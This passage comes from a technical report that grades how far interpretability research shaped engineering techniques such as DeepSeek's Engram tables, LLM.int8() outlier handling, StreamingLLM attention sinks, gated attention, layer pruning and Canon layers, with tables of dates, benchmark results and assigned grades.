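| PopQA (facts about little-known subjects, %) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

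At equal size, models with lookup tables scored 5.0 points higher on the reasoning puzzles than models without them, but only 0.2 points higher on PopQA, which tests factual recall. This fits the premise if the tables mainly spare the early layers some work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 points on PopQA when Chen and colleagues set its tables to zero, but the small gain at equal size suggests that a model without tables would have stored many of the lost facts elsewhere. The research models are far smaller than V4.1-Flash, though, so their results don't measure how much Engram contributes to it.

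### Where to put the tables

If the tables save the early layers from rebuilding names, they should work best near the start of the network. Cheng and colleagues tested this by adding 1.6 billion parameters of tables to a 12-layer model with three billion parameters. The loss without tables was 1.808. A single module gave the lowest loss, 1.770, at layer 2, and the loss rose as they moved the module deeper. Layer 1 was worse than layer 2, probably because the gate there has too little information about the context. Two smaller modules at layers 2 and 6 did slightly better than the single module, with a loss of 1.768.

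This agrees with the premise, but the Qwen team found only a small difference between an early and a late position in its own tests. Cheng and colleagues also had a practical reason not to place the tables at the very start, since the system fetches the rows from ordinary memory while the first layers compute. Generation slowed by less than 3 per cent with a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory, which could be reason enough for an engineer to want one.

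### Looking inside afterwards

Once Engram worked, its designers, Cheng and colleagues, used interpretability tools to explain why. They used the logit lens, introduced in a 2020 post by nostalgebraist, to read a provisional prediction from each layer, and measured how far each was from the model's final prediction. The distance was smaller with Engram, especially in the early layers, so the model's predictions approached the final one sooner.

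Engram's designers also compared the models with and without tables using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar to one another. Layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the model without tables. They take this to mean that Engram effectively makes a network deeper.

Both results are post hoc explanations, so they are grade 2. They are also a little weaker as evidence for the theory than they appear. The CKA comparison used only the last tokens of named entities, where the tables should help most, so seven layers of extra depth is a best case. The paper's picture of gates opening on phrases like "Alexander the Great" shows gates that the designers selected, out of eight per token, because they matched such patterns best.

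Chen and colleagues, who did not help design Engram, give firmer evidence about what the gates do. They were trying to store the tables of V4.1-Flash in fewer bits. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Over 4,000 questions, they scored each lookup by how much an error in it would disturb the model. In one group of tables, rows for very common phrases made up 32 per cent of the lookups but only 3.8 per cent of the total score. The module therefore matters most on rare names, which fits the finding about names better than it fits the picture of fixed phrases.

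### From the research model to two products

The only purpose the introduction to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives for Engram is to strengthen the model's capabilities. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar module called Per-Layer Embedding. Chen and colleagues examined both.

| | Engram research model | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in tables | 5.7 billion | 196 billion | 51 billion |
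| Phrase length in tokens | 2–3 | 2–4 | 2–3 |
| Tables per phrase length | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Layers with a module | 2 and 15 | 2 and 15 | 2 |
| Merges similar tokens | yes | yes | no |
| Short convolution | yes | no | yes |

Both products use nearly the same hashing and gate, including an identical small change to the gate formula that the research version lacked. The Qwen team credits Engram for the gate but justifies its own tables by capacity and cost. Interpretability research therefore reached a second large developer through Engram's design, but seemingly without the premise behind that design.

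### Does Engram merit grade 4?

The main reason for doubt is the older work on n-gram embeddings. Claude Shannon was predicting text from short runs of preceding symbols in 1948. In 2017, FastText represented words using learned vectors for word fragments, and another paper showed how to keep embedding tables small by using several hash functions. N-Grammer added n-grams to a transformer in 2022, two years before Patchscopes. In 2025, OverEncoding and the Byte Latent Transformer both looked up hashed n-grams, and SCONE used a small extra network for common phrases. Cheng and colleagues cite all of these, along with two 2026 papers on models with very large tables.

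The finding about names cannot have led to N-Grammer. It might have influenced the 2025 designs, but by then adding n-gram tables to a language model was an established idea that several teams were pursuing.

Cheng and colleagues report that OverEncoding brought no meaningful improvement to mixture-of-experts models even when its tables made the model larger, whereas Engram helped at equal size. Their tests suggest that the finding about names did not lead to the changes that made the difference, which weakens the case for grade 4. Performance suffered most when they removed the gate, the merging of similar tokens, or the separate gates for each of the network's four residual streams. None of these required Patchscopes. Cheng and colleagues introduced the gate to deal with collisions and ambiguous words, and merged tokens to avoid wasting rows. The separate gates suit a backbone that DeepSeek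 had already chosen.

The best argument for grade 4 is that the interpretability finding could have given DeepSeek the confidence to run the expensive comparisons. Earlier tables had given modest results, so devoting about a quarter of a large model's parameters to one was risky. The finding that ordinary models use six layers to process a name is a reason to think that earlier teams had built the tables badly, not that tables were a bad idea. But the comparisons, once run, were persuasive without the finding, and the low cost of ordinary memory gave every developer a reason to try tables.

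Engram therefore stays at grade 3. At least three other teams published related designs in 2025, so a gated n-gram table would probably have reached a large model within about a year even without the finding, which may have saved some months. This is a guess, and the dated records of DeepSeek's early experiments could change it. If the team was testing tables before anyone there had read about Diana, the finding saved no time.

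## Cases in which engineers got there first or the explanation came later

The designers of Engram and H3 had read the findings they built on. The history is less clear for low-bit quantization, attention sinks and pruning. In each case, engineers ran into a problem while trying to make a model smaller, faster or able to run for longer, and some looked inside the network for the cause. Interpretability researchers had often published a related observation years earlier, but the engineers mostly do not credit them in their own accounts.

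### Outlier features before low-bit quantization needed them

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) described outlier dimensions in BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, and in several related models. Each layer of BERT ends with a normalisation step that multiplies every dimension by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. The researchers looked for dimensions in which both the scaling factor and the bias were at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. Two of the 768 dimensions in the base version of BERT qualified.

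They then set those numbers to zero. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, zeroing 48 weights raised the loss on Wikipedia text from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 randomly chosen weights of the same kind raised it only to 2.00. This was surprising because earlier studies had removed large parts of BERT with little harm.

The models could learn to work without the outliers, though. Disabling BERT's two outlier dimensions after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) lowered scores by up to 44.1 points, while disabling them before fine-tuning lowered scores by at most 2.9 points.

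Luo and colleagues independently reached a similar result in 2021. That September, Bondarenko and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm reported that such outliers degrade low-bit versions of BERT, and linked them to attention heads that focus on the separator, the token that marks the end of a passage. Puccetti and colleagues (2022), in *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, connected the outliers to how often tokens occur in the training data, and again to attention on special tokens.

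### How LLM.int8() works around the outliers

In August 2022 Tim Dettmers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and three colleagues released LLM.int8(), a way to run a language model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the model needs. The simplest method divides a list of numbers by the largest absolute value in it, multiplies by 127 and rounds:

$$q_i = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127\,x_i}{\max_j |x_j|}\right).$$

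Dettmers's 2022 blog post *llm int8 and emergent features* works through an example with ten activations. Nine lie between −2.11 and 0.34, and the tenth is −67. With the −67 included, neighbouring 8-bit values stand for numbers about 0.53 apart. Three of the nine ordinary values become zero, five become plus or minus 0.53, and only −2.11 keeps its value. The average error is 0.12, compared with about 0.015 for a typical list without an outlier, and after a few layers these errors turn the model's output into noise.

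The usual remedy of using more scaling factors, such as a separate one for each token's vector, does not help here because the outliers sit in the same dimensions for most tokens, so most vectors contain one. But their consistent position also makes the outliers easy to separate out. LLM.int8() multiplies the few affected dimensions in 16-bit precision and the rest, which hold more than 99.9 per cent of the values, in 8-bit.

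The team chose the boundary by experiment. The damage stopped once the method treated every activation of magnitude 6 or more as an outlier. The team also studied how outliers change with scale, using models of up to 13 billion parameters from three training programs. In the smallest models, outliers appeared in some layers for some inputs. The share of affected layers rose from 65 to 100 per cent between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the size at which ordinary 8-bit methods began to fail. A 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outlier values in a 2,048-token text, all in six dimensions.

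The team also deleted the outliers, as Kovaleva and colleagues had done with BERT. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent when they deleted seven random dimensions.

### What Dettmers knew

The paper on the method cites seven earlier works on outliers, including those of Kovaleva, Bondarenko, Luo and Puccetti and their colleagues, and presents its analysis as extending theirs to larger scale. The team therefore knew the literature by publication, but it is less clear whether the literature prompted the work. In the blog post, Dettmers writes of features that "I found in transformers at scale", without mentioning earlier analyses or saying how he first noticed the features. His doctoral thesis, *Accessible Foundation Models*, describes the method as resting on the "discovery and characterization" of the outliers.

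His reasons for working on quantization had nothing to do with interpretability. In 2023 he said on Stephen Hsu's podcast, Manifold, that he liked making data flow through a system efficiently, and that he wanted students with a single computer under their desks to be able to use large models. He also said that an extreme value is probably an error in most measurements, but in a neural network it may mean that a detector has found a strong match, so engineers should keep it. This is an interpretation of what activations mean, and he uses it to decide how to allocate bits.

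In the blog post, Dettmers offers a fuller theory, which he labels speculative. He suggests that transformers use outlier dimensions to cancel features they do not need, and that a fixed position lets every layer find the cancelling signal. Kovaleva's group had pointed to normalisation, Puccetti's to token frequency and Bondarenko's to particular attention patterns. LLM.int8() relied only on the outliers being large, important and always in the same few places, not on any of these explanations being right.

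### Would 8-bit inference have come anyway?

A finding with exactly those three properties had been published 15 months earlier. But until 2022 few engineers outside the big companies had a model large enough for the outliers to cause problems. Meta released the weights of its OPT models, with up to 175 billion parameters, in May 2022. Anyone who tried to quantize the larger ones would have seen ordinary methods fail, and printing the activations is an obvious next step.

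Other teams also made progress on 8-bit models without separating out the outliers. ZeroQuant, developed in parallel, used finer groups of scaling factors and kept full quality at 20 billion parameters, though it required custom GPU code. In October 2022 Frantar and colleagues released GPTQ, which compresses only the stored weights, to as few as three or four bits. It leaves the activations in 16 bits, which makes activation outliers much less of a problem. Some later models lose very little accuracy under the simple methods that fail on OPT, so scale does not inevitably produce the outliers.

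| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Kovaleva and colleagues describe outlier dimensions in BERT and related models |
| September 2021 | Bondarenko and colleagues show that outliers spoil low-bit versions of BERT |
| May 2022 | Puccetti and colleagues link outliers to token frequency; Meta releases OPT |
| August 2022 | Dettmers and his team release LLM.int8() |
| October 2022 | GPTQ compresses weights and leaves activations alone |

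LLM.int8() gets grade 3 because its paper says that understanding the outliers made the method possible. Most of that understanding came from the team's own analysis. The earlier publications get grade 1 based on the printed evidence, though they may have contributed more. Without any of this work, 8-bit inference at 175 billion parameters would probably have arrived a few months later. The method reached many users because the Hugging Face library, which a large share of open-model users rely on, included it from the start.

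### Attention sinks, found while trying to run a model forever

In 2019 Kevin Clark and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT went to the separator token. One head connected direct objects to their verbs, and for words that were not nouns it attended mostly to the separator. The researchers proposed that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. As a check, they estimated the effect of changing this attention and found that from about layer 5 onwards the output would hardly change. Kobayashi and colleagues supported this explanation in 2020 by showing that the vectors BERT copies from such tokens are small.

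Guangxuan Xiao, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across the effect during an internship at Meta in 2023, while working on a different problem: how to run a language model on an endless stream of text, such as a conversation that lasts all day. The model cannot store keys and values for every token, and the natural solution, keeping only those of the last thousand or so, failed badly. On a book of 65,000 tokens, it gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 a perplexity of 5,158. Recomputing the window from scratch for every new token gave 5.43, but is very slow.

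Models that kept only the most recent tokens failed as soon as the first tokens of the text dropped out of the window. Xiao and his colleagues found that many attention heads put most of their weight on those first tokens, which they called attention sinks. Their method, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens along with the recent ones, and it brought perplexity back to 5.40. Replacing the four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content barely mattered. StreamingLLM prevents the failure but does not extend the model's memory, since the model still has access only to the recent text.

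The usual explanation of sinks is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Clark and colleagues had proposed something close to this four years earlier. An engineer could have predicted from their result that dropping a sink would cause trouble, although BERT's separators appear at the ends of passages and Llama's sinks at the start. But the StreamingLLM team set out to fix the failure of the sliding window, and they diagnosed it by examining the model they were working with.

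The team did have some relevant experience. Xiao led SmoothQuant, a 2022 quantization method designed to deal with outlier features, and Mike Lewis of Meta is an author of both StreamingLLM and LLM.int8(). The StreamingLLM paper notes that sinks and quantization outliers appear to be related.

Three other teams reached neighbouring results within about four months:

- In June 2023 Bondarenko and colleagues traced outliers to heads that try to do nothing. They proposed changing the softmax so that a weight can be exactly zero, or adding a gate that lets a head switch itself off.
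- In July 2023 Evan Miller, a software engineer, argued in a blog post that the softmax formula has a bug. He proposed adding 1 to its denominator so that a head can abstain.
- In September 2023 Darcet and colleagues found that large image models store odd, high-valued vectors in uninformative patches of background. Adding a few empty tokens for the purpose cleaned up the images of the model's attention.

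This is a clear case of independent rediscovery. Two of the groups were trying to compress or run models, one was studying images, and Miller was reading a formula. If Xiao had not found that a model depends on its first tokens, someone else very likely would have.

More complete explanations of sinks appeared only after StreamingLLM had been running for months. In 2024 Sun and colleagues showed that a few enormous activations on the sink tokens act as fixed biases and draw attention to those tokens. Gu and colleagues found that sinks form during training once the model has started to learn well, and that small models trained without softmax normalisation do not develop them. In 2025 Barbero and colleagues argued that sinks are useful because they stop a deep network from blending the vectors of different tokens too much.

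### Qwen's gate and gpt-oss's bias

The Qwen team's gated attention is a cleaner example of an explanation that came second. In May 2025 the team published a comparison of more than 30 ways to add gates to attention, in models of 1.7 and 15 billion parameters. Gates had been common in neural networks since the 1990s, and the team wanted to know what they actually do in attention. The best variant multiplies each head's output by a number between zero and one for each dimension,

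$$Y = \sigma(XW_g)\odot \mathrm{Attention}(X),$$

where $X$ is the input to the layer, $W_g$ a learned matrix and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. The gated models had lower loss and trained more stably. When the team looked inside, the share of attention that went to the first token had fallen from about 47 per cent to about 5. A head that can close its gate does not need a sink.

The team had therefore chosen the gate by trial and later found that it removed sinks. On the evidence of that paper, sinks get grade 2. But Bondarenko and colleagues had proposed gated attention in 2023 to remove sinks, and the Qwen team mentions their result on BERT and image models. A reader of the 2023 paper could have started from the explanation and arrived at nearly the same gate. Qwen's developers put gated attention into Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, and by then its effect on sinks was part of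 the case for it. So the grade for later Qwen models may be 3. Their Gated Residual, which followed in 2026, is based on a similar explanation about outliers.

Xiao has also written his own account of the discovery, in a 2025 blog post. He presents gpt-oss, which OpenAI released that August, as a model with the mechanism built in. This is right about the function and a little loose about the form. There is no sink token in gpt-oss. Instead, each head has a learned number $b$ in the denominator of its softmax:

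$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

where $s_j$ is the score of position $j$. The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one, and nothing is copied in place of the missing share. With $b=0$ the extra term equals 1, which is Miller's proposal. OpenAI's documentation compares the term to both Miller's idea and attention sinks and gives its purpose as letting a head attend to nothing. That is a stated motivation, so grade 3 seems fair, though a comparison does not say which of the two the designers started from, or whether they started from either.

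| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2019 | Clark and colleagues find that BERT's heads attend to separators |
| June 2023 | Bondarenko and colleagues propose gates and a changed softmax |
| July 2023 | Miller proposes adding 1 to the denominator |
| September 2023 | StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens |
| February 2024 to April 2025 | Sun, Gu and Barbero, each with colleagues, explain the sinks |
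| May 2025 | The Qwen team reports that gating removes them |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss with a bias in the softmax |

StreamingLLM gets grade 3 for its own finding. The 2019 observation that idle heads attend to an uninformative token gets grade 0 or 1 for every engineering step in the table. Neglecting it may have caused some delay, since the first proposals to let idle heads do nothing came four years later.

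### Removing heads and layers

Two analyses in May 2019 made redundant attention heads widely known. Michel and colleagues removed heads from trained models and found that many made little difference, and that some layers worked with a single head. They chose which heads to remove by using the gradient to estimate how much the loss would change without each one. Voita and colleagues trained a translation model to switch off its own heads. Removing 38 of the 48 heads in its encoder lowered its score on BLEU, the standard translation metric, by only 0.15 points. The heads that survived longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to a neighbouring word or following a grammatical relation. The pruning procedure did not use information about these functions, which the researchers identified separately.

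According to Kovaleva and colleagues, compressing transformers "quickly became a subfield of its own" after these first reports of redundancy in BERT. The order of events is right, but it is weak evidence that the reports led to the compression work. One of the works they cite for the new subfield stores BERT in eight bits, and another trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Neither method requires knowing that heads are redundant. Google's and Facebook's engineers had ample reason to shrink BERT because it was expensive to run.

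Deleting parts of a network and measuring the change in loss is also a much older practice than transformers. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs estimated how much a network's error would grow without each weight, and removed those that mattered least. GPTQ descends from that line of work. In 2016 Veit and colleagues deleted single layers from trained image classifiers with residual connections and found little effect.

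Current methods for removing layers and heads divide roughly according to what they measure.

| Method | What decides the removal | Guided by |
|---|---|---|
| LayerDrop (Facebook, 2019) | random omission of layers during training, so that any can go later | neither |
| ShortGPT, and Gromov and colleagues (2024) | how little a layer changes the vectors that pass through it | internals |
| Minitron (NVIDIA, 2024) | size of the activations of each neuron and head; for whole layers, also the effect on perplexity | both |
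| Puzzle (NVIDIA, 2024–2025) | change in the model's output when a cheaper block replaces the original | deletion or replacement |

Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half of the layers of some open models, mostly deeper ones, with little loss on question-answering tests after some repair training. They reasoned that if a layer barely changes the running total in the residual stream, removing it will have little effect on the layers after it. This counts as an interpretability finding here, and they stated it as the premise of their method, so the case gets grade 3.

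NVIDIA's methods come closest to commercial practice. With Puzzle, the company cut Meta's Llama 3.3 from 70 to 49 billion parameters and released the result in 2025. The procedure swaps one block at a time for a cheaper version, such as one with a smaller feed-forward part or no attention, and measures how much worse the model gets. A solver then picks the combination that degrades the model least within given memory and speed limits. The procedure doesn't require knowing what any layer does. For Minitron, NVIDIA's engineers ranked heads by their activations, but when they narrowed Llama 3.1 from 8 to 4 billion parameters, they kept the number of heads and cut the feed-forward blocks and vector width instead. The redundancy of heads, the best-known result of 2019, seems to have influenced engineering less than the redundancy of layers. Neither of the two 2026 models audited earlier had heads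 or layers removed after training.

Early exit, in which a model stops at an intermediate layer when its prediction seems settled, also came before the related interpretability finding. The logit lens, which shows that predictions often settle early, appeared in August 2020. Elbayad and colleagues at Facebook had already published a translation model with an output at every layer in October 2019, and engineers had built early exits into image classifiers by 2016. In 2024, Meta's researchers based LayerSkip on their own measurement of a model's internals. They read off the prediction at each layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama and found that on coding problems it needed about 23 of its 32 layers on average. They then trained models to predict well from earlier layers and used the early guesses as drafts for the full model to check.

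| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 | LeCun and colleagues remove weights by their estimated effect on the error |
| 2016 | Veit and colleagues delete layers from image classifiers; others add early exits |
| May 2019 | Michel, Voita and their colleagues report redundant heads |
| October 2019 | Elbayad and colleagues build a translation model that can exit early |
| August 2020 | nostalgebraist introduces the logit lens |
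| 2024 | Layer similarity guides pruning; LayerSkip drafts from early layers |
| 2025 | NVIDIA releases a Llama cut down by measuring replacements |

The published analyses of heads get grade 1 for head and layer removal as a whole. Early exit for transformers gets grade 0 with respect to the logit lens, because early exit came first.

### When the engineer does the analysis

In these cases it is hard to say who the interpretability researchers were. At a conference in 2022, Dettmers tried out two pitches for his paper, one about efficient inference and one about outliers that change how transformers work. He concluded that nobody cares about quantization as long as it does its job. He wrote his blog post mostly about the outliers and said his next project would be to understand them. When he deleted six or seven dimensions to see what broke, he did what Kovaleva's group had done, and nobody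 could tell from the experiment alone which of the two wanted a faster model. Kovaleva and colleagues note that researchers prune models both for efficiency and for analysis, and say that their own purpose is analysis.

Orgad and colleagues call any work interpretability-oriented if it aims to explain or analyse a model, and they count a method as informed by interpretability if it uses insights "drawn either from the work itself or prior work". By that standard, the analysis in LLM.int8() is interpretability research and the method that follows from it is a success for the field. Defining interpretability research as work done by the interpretability community gives nearly the opposite result, since few people would have described the LLM.int8() or StreamingLLM teams as interpretability researchers.

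This reference defines interpretability by internals, which falls in between and leaves some borderline cases. Puzzle's procedure intervenes on the model's internals, but its scores show only that some blocks are more dispensable than others, not how the network processes its inputs, so they don't meet the definition. Another borderline case is a four-bit number format that Dettmers described on Manifold. It assumes that a network's weights follow a bell curve and spaces its 16 values so that each covers an equal share of the weights. The format uses knowledge of a trained network, but only of the statistics of its weights. It might fit the broad category of interpretability and analysis.

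| Technique | Any analysis of a model counts | Only results about internals count, whoever found them | Only earlier work by interpretability researchers counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| StreamingLLM | 3 | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Qwen's gated attention (2025 paper) | 2 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Softmax bias in gpt-oss | 3 | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Layer removal by similarity | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Block replacement with Puzzle | 3 | 0 | 0 |

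Most of the grades in the middle column are high, which is encouraging for anyone asking whether it helps to look inside models. The grades in the last column, which bears on whether a separate field of interpretability research speeds engineers up, are all low. The table gives only part of the answer to that second question, because engineers borrowed habits as well as results, and it does not show the habits. Deleting a component and measuring the effect, plotting attention weights and reading predictions from middle layers were all common in published analyses of BERT by 2020, and some of these methods are much older. Xiao may never have needed Clark's paper to think of looking at where Llama's attention went, but by 2023 this was normal practice for engineers.

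## Experiments on whether interpretability findings help in choosing architectures

Nobody can test whether Xiao's team would have found attention sinks earlier or later if they had read different work. No published study appears to have run the same design search with and without an interpretability finding. Some studies test narrower questions, such as whether small tasks suggested partly by interpretability research can predict which architectures do well at full size, and whether acting on a diagnosis works better than guessing.

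### Predicting large models from small tasks

The largest of these studies is *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, in which Michael Poli, Armin Thomas and colleagues looked for a way to rank designs using little compute, before training them in full. They chose six synthetic tasks that a small model can learn in minutes. Three are versions of associative recall, one of them with keys and values that span several tokens and another with irrelevant tokens mixed in. In selective copying, the model repeats certain tokens in order and ignores the rest. In compression, it packs a whole sequence into the vector at one position, and a small network must recover every token from that vector. In memorisation, it learns a fixed table of pairs during training.

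Interpretability influenced this choice of tasks. The recall tasks came through H3, Hyena and *Zoology*, and the team based the compression task on the finding that early layers gather information from several tokens into one position. Engram draws on essentially the same finding, in the case of names.

The team tested 21 architectures of two blocks each, combining attention, Hyena, Mamba and other layers. Models without attention all had the same amount of memory. The team trained each architecture with six combinations of settings and counted only the best. Hybrids that alternated two kinds of layer were on average 8.1 per cent more accurate than designs with one kind.

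The team then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on the Pile. Architectures differ in how best to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more training text, so the team compared each at its own best division. For a budget $C$, that gives the loss

$$\ell(C)=\min_{c(N,D)=C} L(N,D),$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $c$ the cost and $L$ the loss. Designs with higher average scores on the small tasks had lower perplexity at every budget. The best hybrids had up to 20 per cent lower perplexity than the leading uniform designs for the same computation.

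This is evidence that small tasks can predict performance at scale, but it is weaker than it looks, because the 500 models are many sizes of about eight designs. A test of whether scores predict rankings has only as many data points as there are designs. The team plots the relation but gives no coefficient in the text. The correlation was strongest within a family, chiefly a series of Hyena variants that the team had improved step by step using the tasks. The repeat with Mamba compared only the original and one hybrid, which is too few designs to show a correlation. The relation was noisier across families, though engineers would most want help choosing between families. Scores on the memorisation task did not predict anything, perhaps because all the designs did about equally well on it.

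The team also found that the ranking changed when the models read text byte by byte instead of in tokens, and even pure Hyena and Mamba then beat the transformer. This limits what a fixed set of tasks can predict. The team did not compare the tasks with another quick predictor, such as a tiny language model trained on ordinary text for the same few minutes, which might predict the ranking equally well.

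At every budget, the hybrids did best with attention in 25 per cent of their layers. This has held up in practice, as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps full attention in one layer of four. But the 25 per cent figure came from training the large set of language models, so it is not evidence for the usefulness of the small tasks in particular.

### The recall test that H3 and Hyena passed

A synthetic task can also fail to reveal a weakness. H3 and Hyena did almost perfectly on associative recall, but when Simran Arora, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models for *Zoology*, attention still did better on ordinary text. The researchers looked separately at tokens that complete a pair of words seen earlier in the same text, excluding pairs that were common in training. An example is "Rice" after "Tim" in an article that has already mentioned Tim Rice. These tokens made up 6.4 per cent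 of the text but accounted for an average of 82 per cent of attention's advantage. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

The older test had one question per sequence, always at the end, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. Real text requires many recalls at unpredictable places, so *Zoology* introduced a version with many questions per sequence and 8,192 symbols. Two-layer attention models solved this version with vectors of 64 numbers for sequences of up to 512 tokens. The convolution models reached 90 per cent accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens. Poli, Thomas and colleagues later adopted the use of many questions, but with at most 128 symbols.

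The researchers then tested the diagnosis by repairing a model. They added attention to three layers of a simple convolution model with about 360 million parameters, but only at some positions. One version used randomly chosen positions, and another used every position whose token had already occurred, where the model might need recall.

| Model | Perplexity, all text | Perplexity, recall tokens |
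|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| Convolution only | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| Attention at random positions | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| Attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| Attention at positions the model learns to choose | 9.59 | 2.61 |
| Attention at all positions in the three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 |

The random control makes this one of the best experiments on the question. The versions with random positions and repeated tokens use the same amount of compute, so the difference between them measures the benefit of knowing where recall is needed. The diagnosis helped again at about 160 million parameters, where perplexity was 11.06 with repeated tokens and 12.13 with random positions. The random result in the larger model is suspiciously bad, though, because the model did worse with the extra attention than without it.

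Even so, the best model in the table used ordinary attention in the same three layers, which an engineer could have chosen without the diagnosis, and it took almost the same compute on texts of 2,048 tokens. Knowing where to attend would matter more on much longer texts, where full attention takes far more compute. The researchers also made the diagnosis by sorting the models' predictions, without needing to look inside the models, so it is not an interpretability finding in the sense used here. Interpretability did give them a reason to care about recall, since they cite the work on induction heads for its link to in-context learning.

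### Canon layers

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, then at Meta, thinks recall and copying are poor tests of architecture because small, shallow models solve them easily. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models on five harder synthetic tasks. These test whether a model can follow a chain of links, trace dependencies through a graph, do arithmetic from memorised tables, and learn a grammar-like structure, and how many facts it can store.

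The work led him to Canon layers, which give each position direct access to the three tokens before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$ and the $w_j$ are learned weights, one for each dimension. In an ordinary transformer, only attention can move information between positions, even from one word to the next. On the synthetic tasks, Canon layers multiplied the number of links a transformer could follow by two to four and improved performance on the graph task by about 30 per cent.

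When he trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real text, most of the gains were too small to distinguish from noise. At that size, a different random seed could change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent. An ordinary study would probably have stopped there and reported that Canon layers do nothing.

Allen-Zhu then repeated the comparison with at least ten times as much text. A later part of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) reports 64 training runs, the largest of which cost about $100,000 each. The table compares transformers trained on a trillion tokens, using the better of two learning rates.

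| Parameters | Average of 13 benchmarks, without and with Canon | MMLU, without and with Canon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7, 58.9 | 44.5, 47.0 | about 25% |
| 3 billion | 62.3, 63.8 | 53.2, 56.1 | about 32% |
| 8 billion | 66.9, 67.7 | 60.6, 62.4 | about 28% |

The last column shows how much less text the Canon model needed to reach the ordinary model's final MMLU score. At every size, the worst run with Canon beat the best run without it on the 13-benchmark average. The Canon models also used a reduced form of positional encoding, so the gain is the combined effect of the two changes.

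The synthetic tasks also predicted that adding Canon layers would let a simple form of linear attention match Gated DeltaNet, which has an extra rule for correcting stored information. At full scale, Gated DeltaNet led by up to 1.1 points without Canon layers, and the two were within 0.3 points with them. This is relevant to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses Gated DeltaNet in most of its layers.

The prediction that transformers learn to follow several links faster than linear models remains untested on real text, because hardly any of the models learned to follow even two. Allen-Zhu gave them three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers clearly beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, scoring about 50 per cent, and most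 of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

Allen-Zhu concludes that small synthetic tasks are often better than real training at telling architectures apart. The Canon gain reappeared in larger runs, which supports him. But he treats agreement between the synthetic and real-text results as evidence for the synthetic tasks, and disagreement as evidence against the real-text experiment. His argument would be more convincing if he named in advance a result at scale that would make him give up one of the tasks.

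His own results varied widely with the choice of task. In one common synthetic test, a model must find an out-of-place sentence about a "magic number" in a long text. Every model scored at least 99.4 per cent when the text was 500 tokens long. When the models had to recall one of five ordinary birth years from 500 tokens of Wikipedia, transformers still scored at least 99.5 per cent, but linear models scored between 72 and 98 per cent. Some of those linear models had beaten the transformers on the benchmark average. Synthetic tasks are usually judged against perplexity and benchmark averages, but these measures can therefore miss a serious weakness too.

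Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Tasklets*, say that studies are hard to compare because they choose, formulate and score such tasks differently. The paper collects the tasks into a shared benchmark, which might at least show whether the studies' disagreements come from the architectures or from the tests.

Allen-Zhu's stated reasons for Canon layers draw little on interpretability. The layers perform the first step of an induction head, recording the previous token, and he uses that step as an illustration. But he found that most of the benefit comes from Canon layers deeper in the network. He justifies the design by how models perform on his tasks, so it gets grade 0 here. David So and colleagues at Google had already found a related design, Primer, by automated search in 2021. Primer applies short convolutions to the queries, keys and values.

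### Training, data selection and steering

Most experiments on training guided by a model's internals concern the later stages of training. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses the components that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations to choose a varied set of instruction examples. *From Insight to Action* (2026) also uses such components to decide which examples to train on. Engineers can ordinarily select examples easily by having another language model score them and keeping the best, so beating a random selection of the same size would be only weak evidence that the sparse autoencoder is useful.

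Orgad and colleagues credit a success in robotics to a different method, influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changed a model's predictions. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used them to drop harmful demonstrations and achieved the best results to date with a third of the original data. The method does not depend on knowing how the network represents anything, so it is a borderline example here. Orgad and colleagues list proposals for optimising training and deployment among those that nobody has validated.

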